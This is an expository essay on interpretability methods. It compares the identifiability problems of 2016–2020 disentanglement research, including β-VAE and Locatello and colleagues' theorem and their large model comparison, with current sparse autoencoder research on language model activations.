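# What disentanglement research can teach sparse autoencoder research

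## Two attempts to find meaningful variables without labels

Disentanglement research and sparse autoencoder research both try to recover, from unlabeled data, a list of variables that each stand for one thing a person could name. Disentanglement researchers, most active from 2016 to 2020, worked mostly on images and looked for the causes behind them, such as an object's position, size, and color. Researchers who train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) work on the internal states of a trained neural network, usually a language model, and look for the concepts those states encode.

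A theorem and a comparison of 12,800 trained models cast doubt on whether disentanglement methods could work without labels (Bachem, *Evaluating the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, 2019). Sparse autoencoders also learn without labels, so the same doubt could apply to them.

### One latent variable per cause

*β-VAE* (Higgins, Matthey et al., 2017) illustrates the goal of disentanglement with an apple. A program that chooses shape, color and size independently can draw a small green apple, a small red one or a big green one. If a learned representation kept these three properties in separate variables, a simple classifier could use the shape variable to recognize shape equally well whatever the color and size. Properties like these, which the experimenter knows because a program generated the images from them, are called the ground-truth factors of the data.

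Their method modifies the variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of neural networks that train together. The encoder receives an image $x$ and returns a mean and a variance for each of a small number of latent variables. A random draw from these distributions gives a list of numbers $z$, and the decoder tries to redraw the image from $z$ alone. Training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \beta \, D_{KL}(q(z|x) \,\|\, p(z)).$$

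The expectation is high when the decoder reconstructs the image well. The divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far the encoder's distributions lie from a fixed reference $p(z)$, a standard Gaussian with independent coordinates. A latent variable with mean 0 and variance 1 for every image adds nothing to this penalty, but it carries no information about the image. The penalty in effect limits how much information the latent variables carry, and $\beta$ sets its strength. An ordinary VAE has $\beta = 1$.

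Higgins and colleagues raised $\beta$ above 1. They reasoned that a tighter limit on information, together with the pressure toward independent coordinates, would lead the encoder to the most efficient description of the data. If independent factors had produced the data, that description should have one latent variable per factor.

*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) showed the effect on pictures of a single blob that varies only in its horizontal and vertical position. An ordinary VAE spread the two positions over four latent variables, while a β-VAE with $\beta = 150$ used two. Two diagonal coordinates would describe the position just as well, so Burgess and colleagues offered a hypothesis for why the latent variables line up with horizontal and vertical. They suggested that factors differ in how much they help the decoder, so the encoder does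 best to encode a different amount of information about each. Since its Gaussians treat every coordinate separately, it can do this only by giving each factor its own coordinate. The argument is weakest for two factors that help equally, and horizontal and vertical position seem to be such a pair. When Burgess and colleagues limited the total information in a related experiment with simple shapes, the two positions received equal shares at low limits.

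To test claims like these, researchers need images generated from known variables. *dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) provides 737,280 small images of white shapes on black, one for each combination of three shapes, six sizes, 40 rotations and 32 by 32 positions. *3D Shapes Dataset* (Burgess and Kim, 2018) does the same with 480,000 images of an object in a room, varying the colors of the floor, wall and object, the object's size and shape, and the angle of view.

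Higgins and colleagues scored a model on the white shapes using pairs of images that shared one factor and differed at random in the others. They took the absolute differences between the latent values of the two images in each pair, averaged these differences over the pairs, and trained a linear classifier to predict the shared factor from the averages. Their β-VAE scored 99.23%, against 61.58% for an ordinary VAE and 84.9% for principal component analysis, a much older linear method. Training used no labels, but the score did, and the choice of $\beta$ partly depended on them. Higgins and colleagues recommended choosing $\beta$ by the score where some labels exist, and otherwise by looking at the images produced by varying each latent variable.

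### Neurons and superposition

SAE researchers instead work with activation vectors from neural networks. A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer outputs a list of numbers called an activation vector. A language model produces one such vector per layer for every token (a word or a piece of a word). In many layers, each number corresponds to one unit, called a neuron.

Researchers can record, silence or stimulate every neuron in a neural network, as Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out, but individual neurons often have no single meaning. One neuron in a small language model is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and one in an image classifier responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

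The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) works out in detail. Suppose a network represents each feature, such as "this text is Korean", as a direction in the space of activations, and an activation vector is the sum of the directions of all features present, each scaled by its strength. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that can be *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. A network can therefore store more features than it has neurons, but with some interference. When one feature is present, others with slightly similar directions appear faintly present too. This does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time, because features that interfere then rarely occur together.

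Elhage and colleagues showed this by training a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

They could observe these results because they had made the features themselves. For a real language model, nobody has a list of the true features to compare with. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis, partly because polysemantic neurons can also appear in networks that have enough neurons for every feature.

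Elhage and colleagues also connected superposition to disentanglement. Disentanglement methods often assume that a small number of important variables explains the data. If a very large number of rare features matters instead, each unimportant alone, generative models may store those features in superposition too, which could be a major reason why disentangling them is hard.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

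If superposition is the right picture, then reading a network's state means finding the directions and working out which of them are present. An SAE is a small extra network that researchers train for this purpose on a large collection of activation vectors. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as

$$z = \sigma(W(x - b)), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + b'.$$

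Here $x$ is an activation vector with $N$ entries. The encoder subtracts a learned offset $b$ and multiplies by a learned matrix $W$ to get $K$ numbers, with $K$ much larger than $N$. The function $\sigma$ then sets most of them to zero. The result $z$ is the code, and its number of nonzero entries, usually averaged over many inputs, is the L0. The matrix $D$ is the dictionary, and each of its $K$ columns is an atom, a direction in activation space. The product $Dz$ is therefore a weighted sum of the few atoms whose entries in the code are nonzero. Adding a second offset $b'$ gives the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.

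A latent is one unit of the SAE, with its encoder weights and its atom. Its feature is the concept it stands for. People or language models add this interpretation afterward, typically by reading the texts on which the latent is most active.

Training minimizes the squared error plus a term that discourages codes with many active latents:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda S(z).$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much reconstruction quality the SAE gives up for sparsity. Researchers often report that quality as explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstructions capture. Some variants drop $S$ and build a limit on the number of active latents into $\sigma$. These are the ones that matter most here:

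- A ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty sets negative values to zero and adds the sum of the remaining ones to the loss, with every atom held at length 1 so that the SAE cannot shrink its code and stretch its atoms to compensate.
- A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest values for each input and sets the rest to zero.
- A BatchTopK SAE keeps the $n \times k$ largest values across a batch of $n$ inputs, so that some inputs get more than $k$ latents and others fewer.
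- A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent, sets values below it to zero, and penalizes the L0 directly.
- A Matryoshka SAE orders its latents in nested groups and requires the smallest group to reconstruct the input alone, then the next larger one, and so on, which pushes general concepts into the early latents.

As a side effect, the L1 penalty lowers the values of latents that should be strongly active, which was one motive for the later designs. The Matryoshka design addresses a different problem, called absorption. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes how a latent for female names may stop responding to "Lily" once the dictionary is large enough to include a latent specifically for "Lily".

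Classical dictionary learning, which is older than SAEs, also looks for atoms and sparse codes, but its algorithms search for the best code separately for each input. This is too slow for the millions or billions of tokens needed for a language model. An SAE's encoder computes the code in one pass. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration on a one-layer language model in *Towards Monosemanticity*. According to Anthropic's summary of that work, they found more than 4,000 features in 512 neurons. Since then, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers have trained SAEs on models as large as GPT-4 and published ready-made ones for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models.

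### Ground truth, seeds, inductive bias and identifiability

Ground truth is the correct answer that a method's output can be checked against. Every image in dSprites, a dataset of white shapes, comes with a record of the shape and its size, rotation and position, so a researcher can check whether a latent variable tracks rotation. An activation vector from a language model comes with no record of the features in it. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill et al., 2025) accepts this lack of ground truth and proposes measures of interpretability as a proxy. One common proxy is the automatic interpretation score. A language model receives a written description of a latent and predicts where the latent will be active, and the score is its success rate or a similar measure. A high score means the description fits the latent, but does not show whether the network itself uses that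 concept.

A seed is the number that starts a random number generator, which sets the initial weights for training. Seed dependence is any difference in the learned features that results from changing only the seed. For example, if two SAEs are trained with the same settings on the same activations but with different seeds, one might learn a single latent for punctuation marks, while the other learns separate latents for periods, commas and question marks.

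An inductive bias is an assumption built into a method that makes it favor one solution among several that fit the data equally well. For example, suppose an SAE has three atoms in a plane, $a = (1, 0)$, $b = (0, 1)$ and $c = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. It can reconstruct the activation $(1, 1)$ exactly as either $a + b$ or $\sqrt{2}\,c$. A sparsity rule favors $c$ because it needs one active latent instead of two, and an L1 penalty also favors $c$ because $\sqrt{2}$ is less than 2. If the network represented "red" along $a$ and "triangle" along $b$, the SAE would represent this activation with a single feature, "red triangle".

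The variants differ in their inductive biases. Using TopK amounts to assuming that every activation contains the same number of features. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxed that rule, and the number of active latents then ranged from one on some inputs to more than 80 on others. *Priors in Time* (2025) makes such assumptions explicit by rewriting each sparsity rule as a prior, a probability distribution over codes that is assumed before any data is observed.

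Identifiability means that the data, together with the method's assumptions, leave only one solution. The equation $x + y = 12$ does not identify $x$ and $y$, but with the added assumption that $x = 2y$, the only solution is $x = 8$ and $y = 4$. For SAEs, the idea has two versions. Statistical identifiability means that independent training runs on the same distribution produce the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and sign of the atoms. Nelson and colleagues also allow a small error. Structural identifiability is a stronger condition, which requires the dictionary and codes to be the true ones that generated the activations, up to order and scale.

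Researchers can check whether runs agree by training twice, even on a real language model, but checking whether a dictionary is the true one requires ground truth. Nelson and colleagues call agreement a prerequisite for truth, because two dictionaries that differ substantially cannot both be correct. But agreement does not guarantee truth, since two runs that share a bias can reach the same wrong answer. For example, two SAEs might both learn a "red triangle" feature.

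### Four parallels

Nelson and two colleagues explicitly liken the instability of SAEs to the earlier findings on disentanglement. One of them, Locatello, also worked on the 2019 comparison. The SAE and disentanglement findings are similar in four ways.

| Parallel | Disentanglement program | Sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Non-unique solutions | Different sets of latent variables can reproduce the same images equally well. | Different dictionaries and codes can reconstruct the same activations equally well. |
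| Seed dependence | Seeds and hyperparameters seemed to matter more than the choice of method (Bachem). | Two runs on the same activations can give different dictionaries and codes (Nelson and colleagues). |
| Metrics without ground truth | The scores need known factors, which real images rarely come with. | The true features are unknown, so researchers rely on proxies such as explained variance and automatic interpretation scores. |
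| Reliance on an assumption | Independent factors produced the data. | Each activation is a sum of a few directions from a large set. |

SAEs differ from disentanglement methods in assuming sparsity rather than independence, and mathematicians have proved that sparsity makes the dictionary unique under certain conditions. Researchers can also inspect and alter the network that an SAE describes, but they usually can't do this with the causes of a photograph. How far does SAE research repeat the problems of disentanglement research, and where does it avoid them?

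## What disentanglement research had found by 2020

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved the theorem and ran the comparison behind these doubts. They presented it at a conference in 2019 and added more metrics and data in a journal article, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020).

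### Two sets of factors behind the same images

Suppose a program draws a disk from two numbers, $z_1$ for its size and $z_2$ for its brightness, and picks each independently from a standard Gaussian. Now rotate the pair by 45 degrees:

$$z_1' = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z_2' = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Rotating a pair of independent standard Gaussian variables $(z_1, z_2)$ produces two new variables that are also independent standard Gaussians. This is because the joint density of the original pair, $\frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-(z_1^2+z_2^2)/2}$, depends only on the distance from the origin, which a rotation doesn't change.

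A second program could therefore pick $z_1'$ and $z_2'$ independently, rotate them back, and pass the result to the first program's drawing routine. It would produce every picture with the same probability as the first program, so no one could tell from the pictures alone which program drew them. But its factors are different. Raising $z_1'$ makes the disk larger and brighter, and raising $z_2'$ makes it smaller and brighter. A representation with one variable for size and one for brightness is therefore disentangled for the first program but entangled for the second.

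Locatello and colleagues proved that the same problem arises for any independent factors with a density, Gaussian or not. Let $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$ with $d > 1$ and $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. Then there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ such that $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, while

$$\frac{\partial f_i(z)}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j$$

almost everywhere. In other words, every new variable depends on every old one. The proof reuses the rotation. It stretches each factor separately until its distribution is Gaussian, applies a rotation or reflection that mixes all the factors, and then undoes the stretching.

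*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), by the same researchers, notes that the problem remains even with infinitely many images. Hyvärinen and Pajunen had reached a similar conclusion in 1999 for nonlinear independent component analysis, an older line of work on recovering independent signals from mixtures. Rotations are hard to rule out even in simpler models. *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) proves that, for one family of models of yes-or-no data, the decoder becomes unique only up to a rotation as the number of observed variables grows.

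### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out recovery without assumptions, but Locatello and colleagues note that recovery may still be possible under stated ones. They add that recovery requires assumptions both in the method, so that the method settles on a particular solution, and about the data, so that this solution is the true one.

Linearity is one such assumption. Suppose the data are a linear mixture of two independent factors, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. Plotted against each other, the factors fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, whose coordinates are not independent, because when one is at its extreme the other must be near zero. The proof avoids this by stretching the factors before rotating them, which a linear model does not allow. Linear independent component analysis can therefore recover factors that are not Gaussian.

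Another way to recover the factors is to observe something besides the images. In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) proved that a VAE can recover the factors, up to simple transformations, if they are independent given some extra variable, such as a label or a time index, and their distributions change with that variable in suitable ways. Suppose the disk's size and brightness vary equally in indoor pictures, but brightness varies more outdoors. The rotated pair is still independent indoors, but its covariance outdoors is half the difference between the variances of size and brightness, which is no longer zero. Requiring independence in both settings therefore rules out the rotated pair.

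Some methods also contain a helpful assumption that nobody put there on purpose. In *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (2018), Rolinek, Zietlow and Martius traced the partial success of VAEs to implementation details. Duan, Matthey and colleagues explain in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (2019) that training pushes the decoder to respond to different latent variables in perpendicular directions. This makes VAEs separate factors by how much they affect the picture, as in the hypothesis of Burgess and colleagues. *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs* (2020) gives a linear example of how this fails when factors have effects of equal size. A rotated model then fits the data just as well and is equally compatible with an encoder that treats each latent variable separately.

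So the existing methods did prefer some solutions over others. Whether they preferred the right ones was a question for experiments.

### Methods, settings and seeds

Locatello and colleagues compared β-VAE and five related methods, each of which adds a penalty to the VAE or changes its existing one. They trained each method with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds on seven datasets, producing more than 12,000 models. All the models had the same network design and ten latent variables. The datasets included dSprites, three harder versions of it (one with pieces of Munch's *The Scream* as background) and 3D Shapes. The journal article added pictures of a real robotic arm, bringing the total to more than 14,000 models on eight datasets.

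As intended, the penalties mostly made latent values sampled from the encoder less correlated. But researchers usually use the encoder's means, not the samples, as the representation, and for several methods the means became *more* correlated as the penalty grew.

To find out what determined the disentanglement scores, Locatello and colleagues predicted each score from the method alone, then from the method and penalty strength together. They attributed the remaining variance to the seed.

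| Source of variance in scores | Conference paper | Average of the journal article's table |
|---|---|---|
| Method | 37% | 43% |
| Penalty strength, given the method | 22% | 21% |
| Random seed | 41% | 36% |

The journal article's text repeats the conference paper's figures, but its own table, which adds one metric and one dataset, averages to the figures in the second column. In both columns, seed and penalty strength together matter more than the method. The choice of method still made a difference, and it mattered more than penalty strength alone.

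The averages also hide large differences between datasets. On a dataset of car images, the method explained 1% of the variance in one score, and the method and penalty strength together explained only 5%. On the *Scream* images, the method explained 90% of the variance in the same score. Locatello and colleagues found no method that was consistently best, and a lucky run with a bad penalty strength often beat an unlucky run with a good one. They acknowledge that the images were mostly synthetic, with a few independent factors, and that they varied no setting except the penalty strength. The shares could be different elsewhere, including for SAEs, where it is also unclear how much of the variance comes from architectures, settings and seeds.

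### Metrics that measured different things

The conference paper used six metrics, and the journal article added a seventh. Most of the metrics ranked models similarly on dSprites and two of its variants, but their rankings agreed only mildly on the other datasets. A metric called Modularity ranked models differently from the rest, and the seventh metric partly did too.

Disentanglement metrics can disagree about which of two models is more disentangled. Two models trained on 3D Shapes looked about equally disentangled when researchers varied one latent variable at a time. The first scored higher on the Mutual Information Gap (MIG), with 0.66 against 0.33, but the second scored higher on DCI Disentanglement, with 0.94 against 0.77.

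The metrics disagree partly because they define disentanglement differently. MIG measures whether each factor is captured by a single latent variable, but it does not penalize a variable that captures several factors. DCI Disentanglement measures whether each latent variable captures a single factor, but it does not penalize spreading a factor over several variables. Both begin by estimating how strongly each latent variable relates to each factor, and Locatello and colleagues found that changing the estimation method could also change the ranking of the models.

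Duan and colleagues make the more basic objection that these metrics accept only one list of factors as correct. We can describe color by hue and saturation, or by amounts of red, green and blue. A model that learns one description gets a low score if the benchmark uses the other, even though neither is more correct. This problem resembles the rotation problem but is milder, and it occurs even when labels are available.

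### Choosing a good model without labels

Unreliable training would matter less if researchers could pick out the good runs afterward. Locatello and colleagues tried this with quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error and the value of the training objective. These quantities showed no clear pattern of correlation with the disentanglement scores.

The researchers also tried reusing settings chosen on labeled data. They picked the method and penalty strength that scored best in one situation, then checked how often a model with those settings did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in another situation. A rule no better than chance would succeed about half the time.

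| What changed between choosing and testing | Conference paper | Journal article |
|---|---|---|
| Seed only | 80.7% | 81.9% |
| Seed and metric | 62.6% | 62.1% |
| Seed and dataset | 59.3% | 59.6% |
| Seed, metric and dataset | 54.9% | 52.7% |

Only the first row shows a large advantage, and achieving it requires labels for the dataset in question. Even with good settings, a researcher would not know which of the 50 seeds had worked.

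Duan and colleagues had more success with the idea that disentangled models should resemble one another, while entangled models should each be entangled differently. Their method trains several models with different seeds and compares them in pairs. A model scores well if each of its informative latent variables closely matches just one in the other model, ignoring order and sign. The resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.54 with those of four label-based metrics, or 0.60 when the comparisons included models with different settings. The label-based metrics correlated with one another at 0.67 on average, so the label-free method came fairly close.

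This method cannot detect a single good model among bad ones, and it often favors models that find only some of the factors. It also relies on the accidental preference described above, which makes successful VAEs converge on the same axes. Locatello and colleagues thought the method might help select stable settings but still called label-free model selection unsolved. Two years later, *Evaluating Disentanglement in Generative Models Without Knowledge of Latent Factors* (2022) described the problem as still open.

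### Whether higher scores helped with later tasks

Researchers wanted disentangled representations partly because they expected other systems to learn from them with fewer labeled examples. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training classifiers to predict the true factors from each representation. They divided the accuracy after 100 examples by the accuracy after 10,000, so a high ratio meant fast learning. Higher disentanglement scores did not reliably correlate with higher ratios. On some datasets they correlated with higher accuracy, but this could be because some metrics partly measure how much information a representation contains.

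The result looks different for harder tasks. *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (van Steenkiste, Locatello and colleagues, 2019) used puzzles in which a model completes a three-by-three grid of images by choosing among six answers. The study trained 3,600 reasoning models on 360 representations. Early in training, higher disentanglement scores correlated with better accuracy, strongly for some metrics and weakly for others, including MIG. After 100,000 training steps, the correlation had largely disappeared, and reconstruction quality predicted accuracy better than disentanglement did. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) repeated the puzzle experiment with models that had received some indirect supervision, and again found a benefit only when there were few training examples.

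*On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations* (2019) also reports that more disentangled representations consistently led to fairer predictions across many models and datasets. The journal article takes these findings into account and suggests that disentanglement helps most with tasks that depend directly on keeping factors apart. Researchers had hoped for a broader benefit, a general gain in learning speed.

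### Three recommendations

Locatello and colleagues ended both versions of the study with three recommendations for future work:

1. **State the assumptions and the supervision.** Researchers should make explicit which inductive biases a method relies on and where labels enter, including indirectly, for example through the choice of settings. Locatello and colleagues also encouraged work that uses weak labels, interaction with the environment or the order of events in time.
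2. **Show a concrete benefit.** Researchers should demonstrate what a particular kind of disentanglement is good for. The study's authors named interpretability and fairness as promising places to look.
3. **Test reproducibly and on varied data.** Locatello and colleagues had found it easy to reach false conclusions from a few methods, metrics or datasets. They released their code and more than 10,000 trained models, and the journal article adds that researchers should specify which property their metric measures.

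## How recovering a network's variables differs from recovering the causes of data

The 2019 theorem is about hidden causes that researchers can study only through the data. An SAE describes a neural network, and researchers can read and change every part of that network. This gives SAE research some kinds of evidence that disentanglement research lacked. But disentanglement researchers could check their results against the known causes of their benchmark images, while a language model may not have a correct set of variables to check against.

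### What access to the network adds

Suppose a VAE trained on photographs has a latent variable that seems to track the size of an object. A researcher can change the variable and look at the image the decoder produces, but this only tests the decoder. To test the real cause, the researcher would have to change the object and take another photograph. With a language model, a researcher can change the activation vector, run the remaining layers, and compare the outputs.

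Researchers can also collect as many activations as their budget allows, since running the network on any text produces them. But more data is of limited help, because the ambiguity in the theorem remains even with infinitely many images.

Choosing the inputs helps more. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026) describes the sparse shift autoencoder, a variant that learns from pairs of samples that differ in some unknown set of concepts. If the pairs vary enough, the method provably recovers the concepts that changed, up to order and scale. It can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together. The pairs serve the same purpose as the labels or time indices that let a VAE recover its factors. Standard SAEs train on one activation at a time from ordinary text, so they don't use this extra information.

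The linear decoder is another difference, because the theorem's proof does not work for linear models. But linearity alone doesn't make the dictionary unique. For any invertible matrix $A$,

$$Dz = (DA^{-1})(Az),$$

so the dictionary $DA^{-1}$ with the code $Az$ gives exactly the same reconstruction as $D$ with $z$. Sparsity counts against many of these alternatives. For example, rotating the code $(1, 0)$ by 45 degrees gives $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, which has two active latents instead of one. The SAE's preference for the first code is helpful if the network really does represent its features as directions and uses only a few at a time. Barez and colleagues regard the assumption about directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

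### What would count as the right answer

Because disentanglement researchers knew the factors behind their images, they could discover that their methods were unreliable. Without that knowledge, they might have counted thousands of models as successes because the reconstructions were good. Nobody can run the same study on a language model, whose variables aren't known in advance, so the lack of an equally damaging result for SAEs is weak evidence that they are reliable.

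Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, define the difference between agreement and truth formally. Let $f$ and $f'$ be the functions from inputs to representations that two training runs learn, where both runs reach the lowest possible loss. The representation is statistically identifiable, up to an error $\epsilon$, if for every such pair there is a simple transformation $h$ with

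$$\|f - h \circ f'\| \le \epsilon.$$

For structural identifiability, a hidden variable $u$ that helped generate the data takes the place of the second run:

$$\|h \circ f - u\| \le \epsilon.$$

Depending on the result, $h$ may be any invertible linear map, only a rotation, or only a change of order and sign. For an SAE, researchers want $h$ to do no more than reorder and rescale the latents.

To state the second condition, researchers have to say what $u$ is. For a rendered image, $u$ is the list of numbers that the drawing program used. An activation vector is generated by the input tokens and the network's weights, and we know both exactly, but neither contains a list of features. When researchers write an activation as a sum of atoms, they are proposing a simpler description of a computation whose details they already have, and $u$ exists only if that description is right.

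Perhaps the description would at least be the same for every network trained on the same text. Nelson and colleagues discuss a 2021 result by Roeder and colleagues that perfect training on unlimited data determines the final representations of a GPT-style model up to an unknown linear map. Such a map would not change the sparse code. If one network has $x = Dz$ and another has $x' = Ax$, then $x' = (AD)z$, so the same latents are active with the same strengths, although the atoms differ.

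Real networks match less closely. Nelson and colleagues compared two independently trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The best linear map between their representations left an average error of 13% of the diameter of the representation space, while the best reordering of coordinates left 22%.

### Smith's critique of the strong feature hypothesis

In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith, who worked on SAEs at Google DeepMind, questions whether networks have a complete list of features. Smith distinguishes two versions of the linear representation hypothesis. The weak version, which Smith considers well supported, is that networks represent some things as directions in activation space. The strong version is that they represent everything this way.

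Many researchers also assume that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand. Together with the strong version, this implies that a long enough list of features would completely describe the network. Smith calls this the strong feature hypothesis. Some AI safety proposals depend on it, such as the proposal to list all of a model's features and check whether any are dangerous.

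One of Smith's objections is that concepts have no natural level of detail. "Dog" could be a simple concept or a compound of many breeds. Suppose a network represents colored shapes using three directions for color and three for shape. A large SAE could learn nine atoms, one for each combination, instead of the six directions the network uses. Sparsity would favor this mistake, as it did with the "red triangle" atom earlier. At the extreme, an SAE could learn a separate atom for every data point. So when a larger SAE finds more features, some of them may be combinations of features that a smaller one already found.

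*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) formally defines an interpretation as a simplified causal model that approximately reproduces the output of part of a network. The model depends on the chosen level of abstraction, so the same part can have several interpretations.

Smith also argues that some variables make sense only inside a computation. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter may not correspond to anything in the program's input or output. If a network had such a variable, reading the texts that activate it most might not reveal what it does.

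Other knowledge may have no variable at all. Smith borrows this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called such knowledge tacit. The chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because a deep search found that it leads to better positions. The program then has a variable for its decision, but the reasons may exist only in the search as a whole. A network could similarly pursue a goal without a direction that represents it.

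These objections apply to different claims. If some knowledge is tacit, no dictionary is complete, but there could still be one correct dictionary for whatever the network does store as directions. The objection about levels of detail is to the claim that only one dictionary is correct. One possible reply is to look at how later layers use the activation. If they read color and shape separately, six atoms describe the network better than nine.

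The strong hypothesis can also be tested. In comments on the post, Smith wrote that the hypothesis seems to predict that SAEs will converge on a single set of features if they are wide enough or tuned well enough. Smith knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models, and later wrote that the post's title should have said that the hypothesis *is* wrong.

### Why low error and sparsity do not identify concepts

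Even if a network has a definite set of features, an SAE may not find them. Joshi and colleagues make this argument using Judea Pearl's three levels of causal questions, where evidence from one level is not enough for claims at a higher one. The first level is association, such as whether a latent is active when a model refuses a request. The second is intervention, such as whether changing the latent changes how often the model refuses. The third is counterfactuals, such as whether the model would have refused a particular request if the latent had been different.

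Training an SAE provides evidence only at the first level. It finds a sparse code $z$ that reconstructs the activations well. To say that the SAE has discovered the network's concepts $c$, a researcher needs something else:

$$z = P \Lambda c,$$

where $P$ only reorders the concepts and $\Lambda$ only rescales them. Success in training doesn't guarantee this, because several sparse decompositions can reach similar values of the objective. A high automatic interpretation score doesn't solve the problem either, since it is also only evidence of association.

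Joshi and colleagues say that low error and a low L1 penalty are necessary but not sufficient for identifying a concept. A low L1 penalty may not even be necessary, because in the "red triangle" example the correct code had the higher L1 penalty.

Joshi and colleagues accept that extra conditions can make the solution unique, for example if the concepts vary enough across contexts, so the argument doesn't rule out identifying concepts with SAEs. But researchers would need to check that their data meet those conditions, which they can't do by looking at the loss.

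Joshi and colleagues also classified 186 claims about models' internals from 50 papers to see how often researchers go beyond their evidence. About half the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. The classification relied heavily on verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use loosely. Joshi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the field's unsettled terminology rather than to unreliable findings.

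### What an intervention can settle

Interventions provide evidence at the second level. Suppose a researcher adds an atom to a model's activations and the model starts refusing harmless requests. This shows that the atom's direction can affect refusal on the tested prompts, but not that the model normally uses this direction to refuse or that no other direction would have the same effect.

For example, suppose the later layers compute two scores from an activation $(x_1, x_2)$. The first score, equal to $x_1$, makes color words more likely, and the second, equal to $x_2$, makes shape words more likely. Here are two dictionaries for this space:

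$$a = (1, 0), \quad b = (0, 1) \qquad \text{and} \qquad p = \tfrac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}}, \quad q = \tfrac{(1, -1)}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Adding $a$ raises the color score, and adding $b$ raises the shape score. Adding $p$ raises both, and adding $q$ raises the color score and lowers the shape score. All four atoms therefore affect the output. Any change a researcher can make with the first dictionary is also possible with the second, since $a = (p + q)/\sqrt{2}$ and $b = (p - q)/\sqrt{2}$. The experiments show that the plane these atoms span matters, but not which pair of atoms is the right one.

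A researcher might still prefer $a$ and $b$ because each changes only one score. This preference is sensible, but it assumes that the network's real variables have separate effects on the outputs people chose to measure. Disentanglement metrics had a similar problem when hue and saturation counted as factors but amounts of red, green and blue did not.

The network's structure may offer a less arbitrary way to choose. Barez and colleagues explain that some layers apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which gives those neurons a special role. The residual stream, the running total that successive layers read and add to, has no such preferred axes, but researchers could still study which directions in it later neurons respond to. However, these neurons are often polysemantic, so the directions may not match single concepts, and the standard SAE objective does not take them into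 account.

Another test replaces the activation with the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and measures how much worse the model predicts text. It can't distinguish two dictionaries that give the same reconstructions, because the later layers receive only $\hat{x}$. It can also make an incomplete dictionary look good. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* points out that an SAE that captures only half or even a tenth of a model's features could still raise the loss by only a small fraction of a unit. Small increases can matter a lot when the loss is low, where going from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than going from 4.5 to 5.0.

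Even a tiny network can have many explanations that pass a strict intervention test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They took two algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate results. To test a candidate, they copied the values of those neurons from a run on one input into a run on another, then checked whether the output changed as it would in the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches between an algorithm and a set of neurons, including some for each algorithm.

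When Méloux and colleagues repeated the search with hidden layers of two to five neurons, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match. The number of matches fell when a network had to learn up to four tasks at once, perhaps because it had less spare capacity. Language models are much larger but also learn far more tasks, so it's hard to know whether they would have more matches or fewer. The experiments also searched for whole algorithms, not SAE features.

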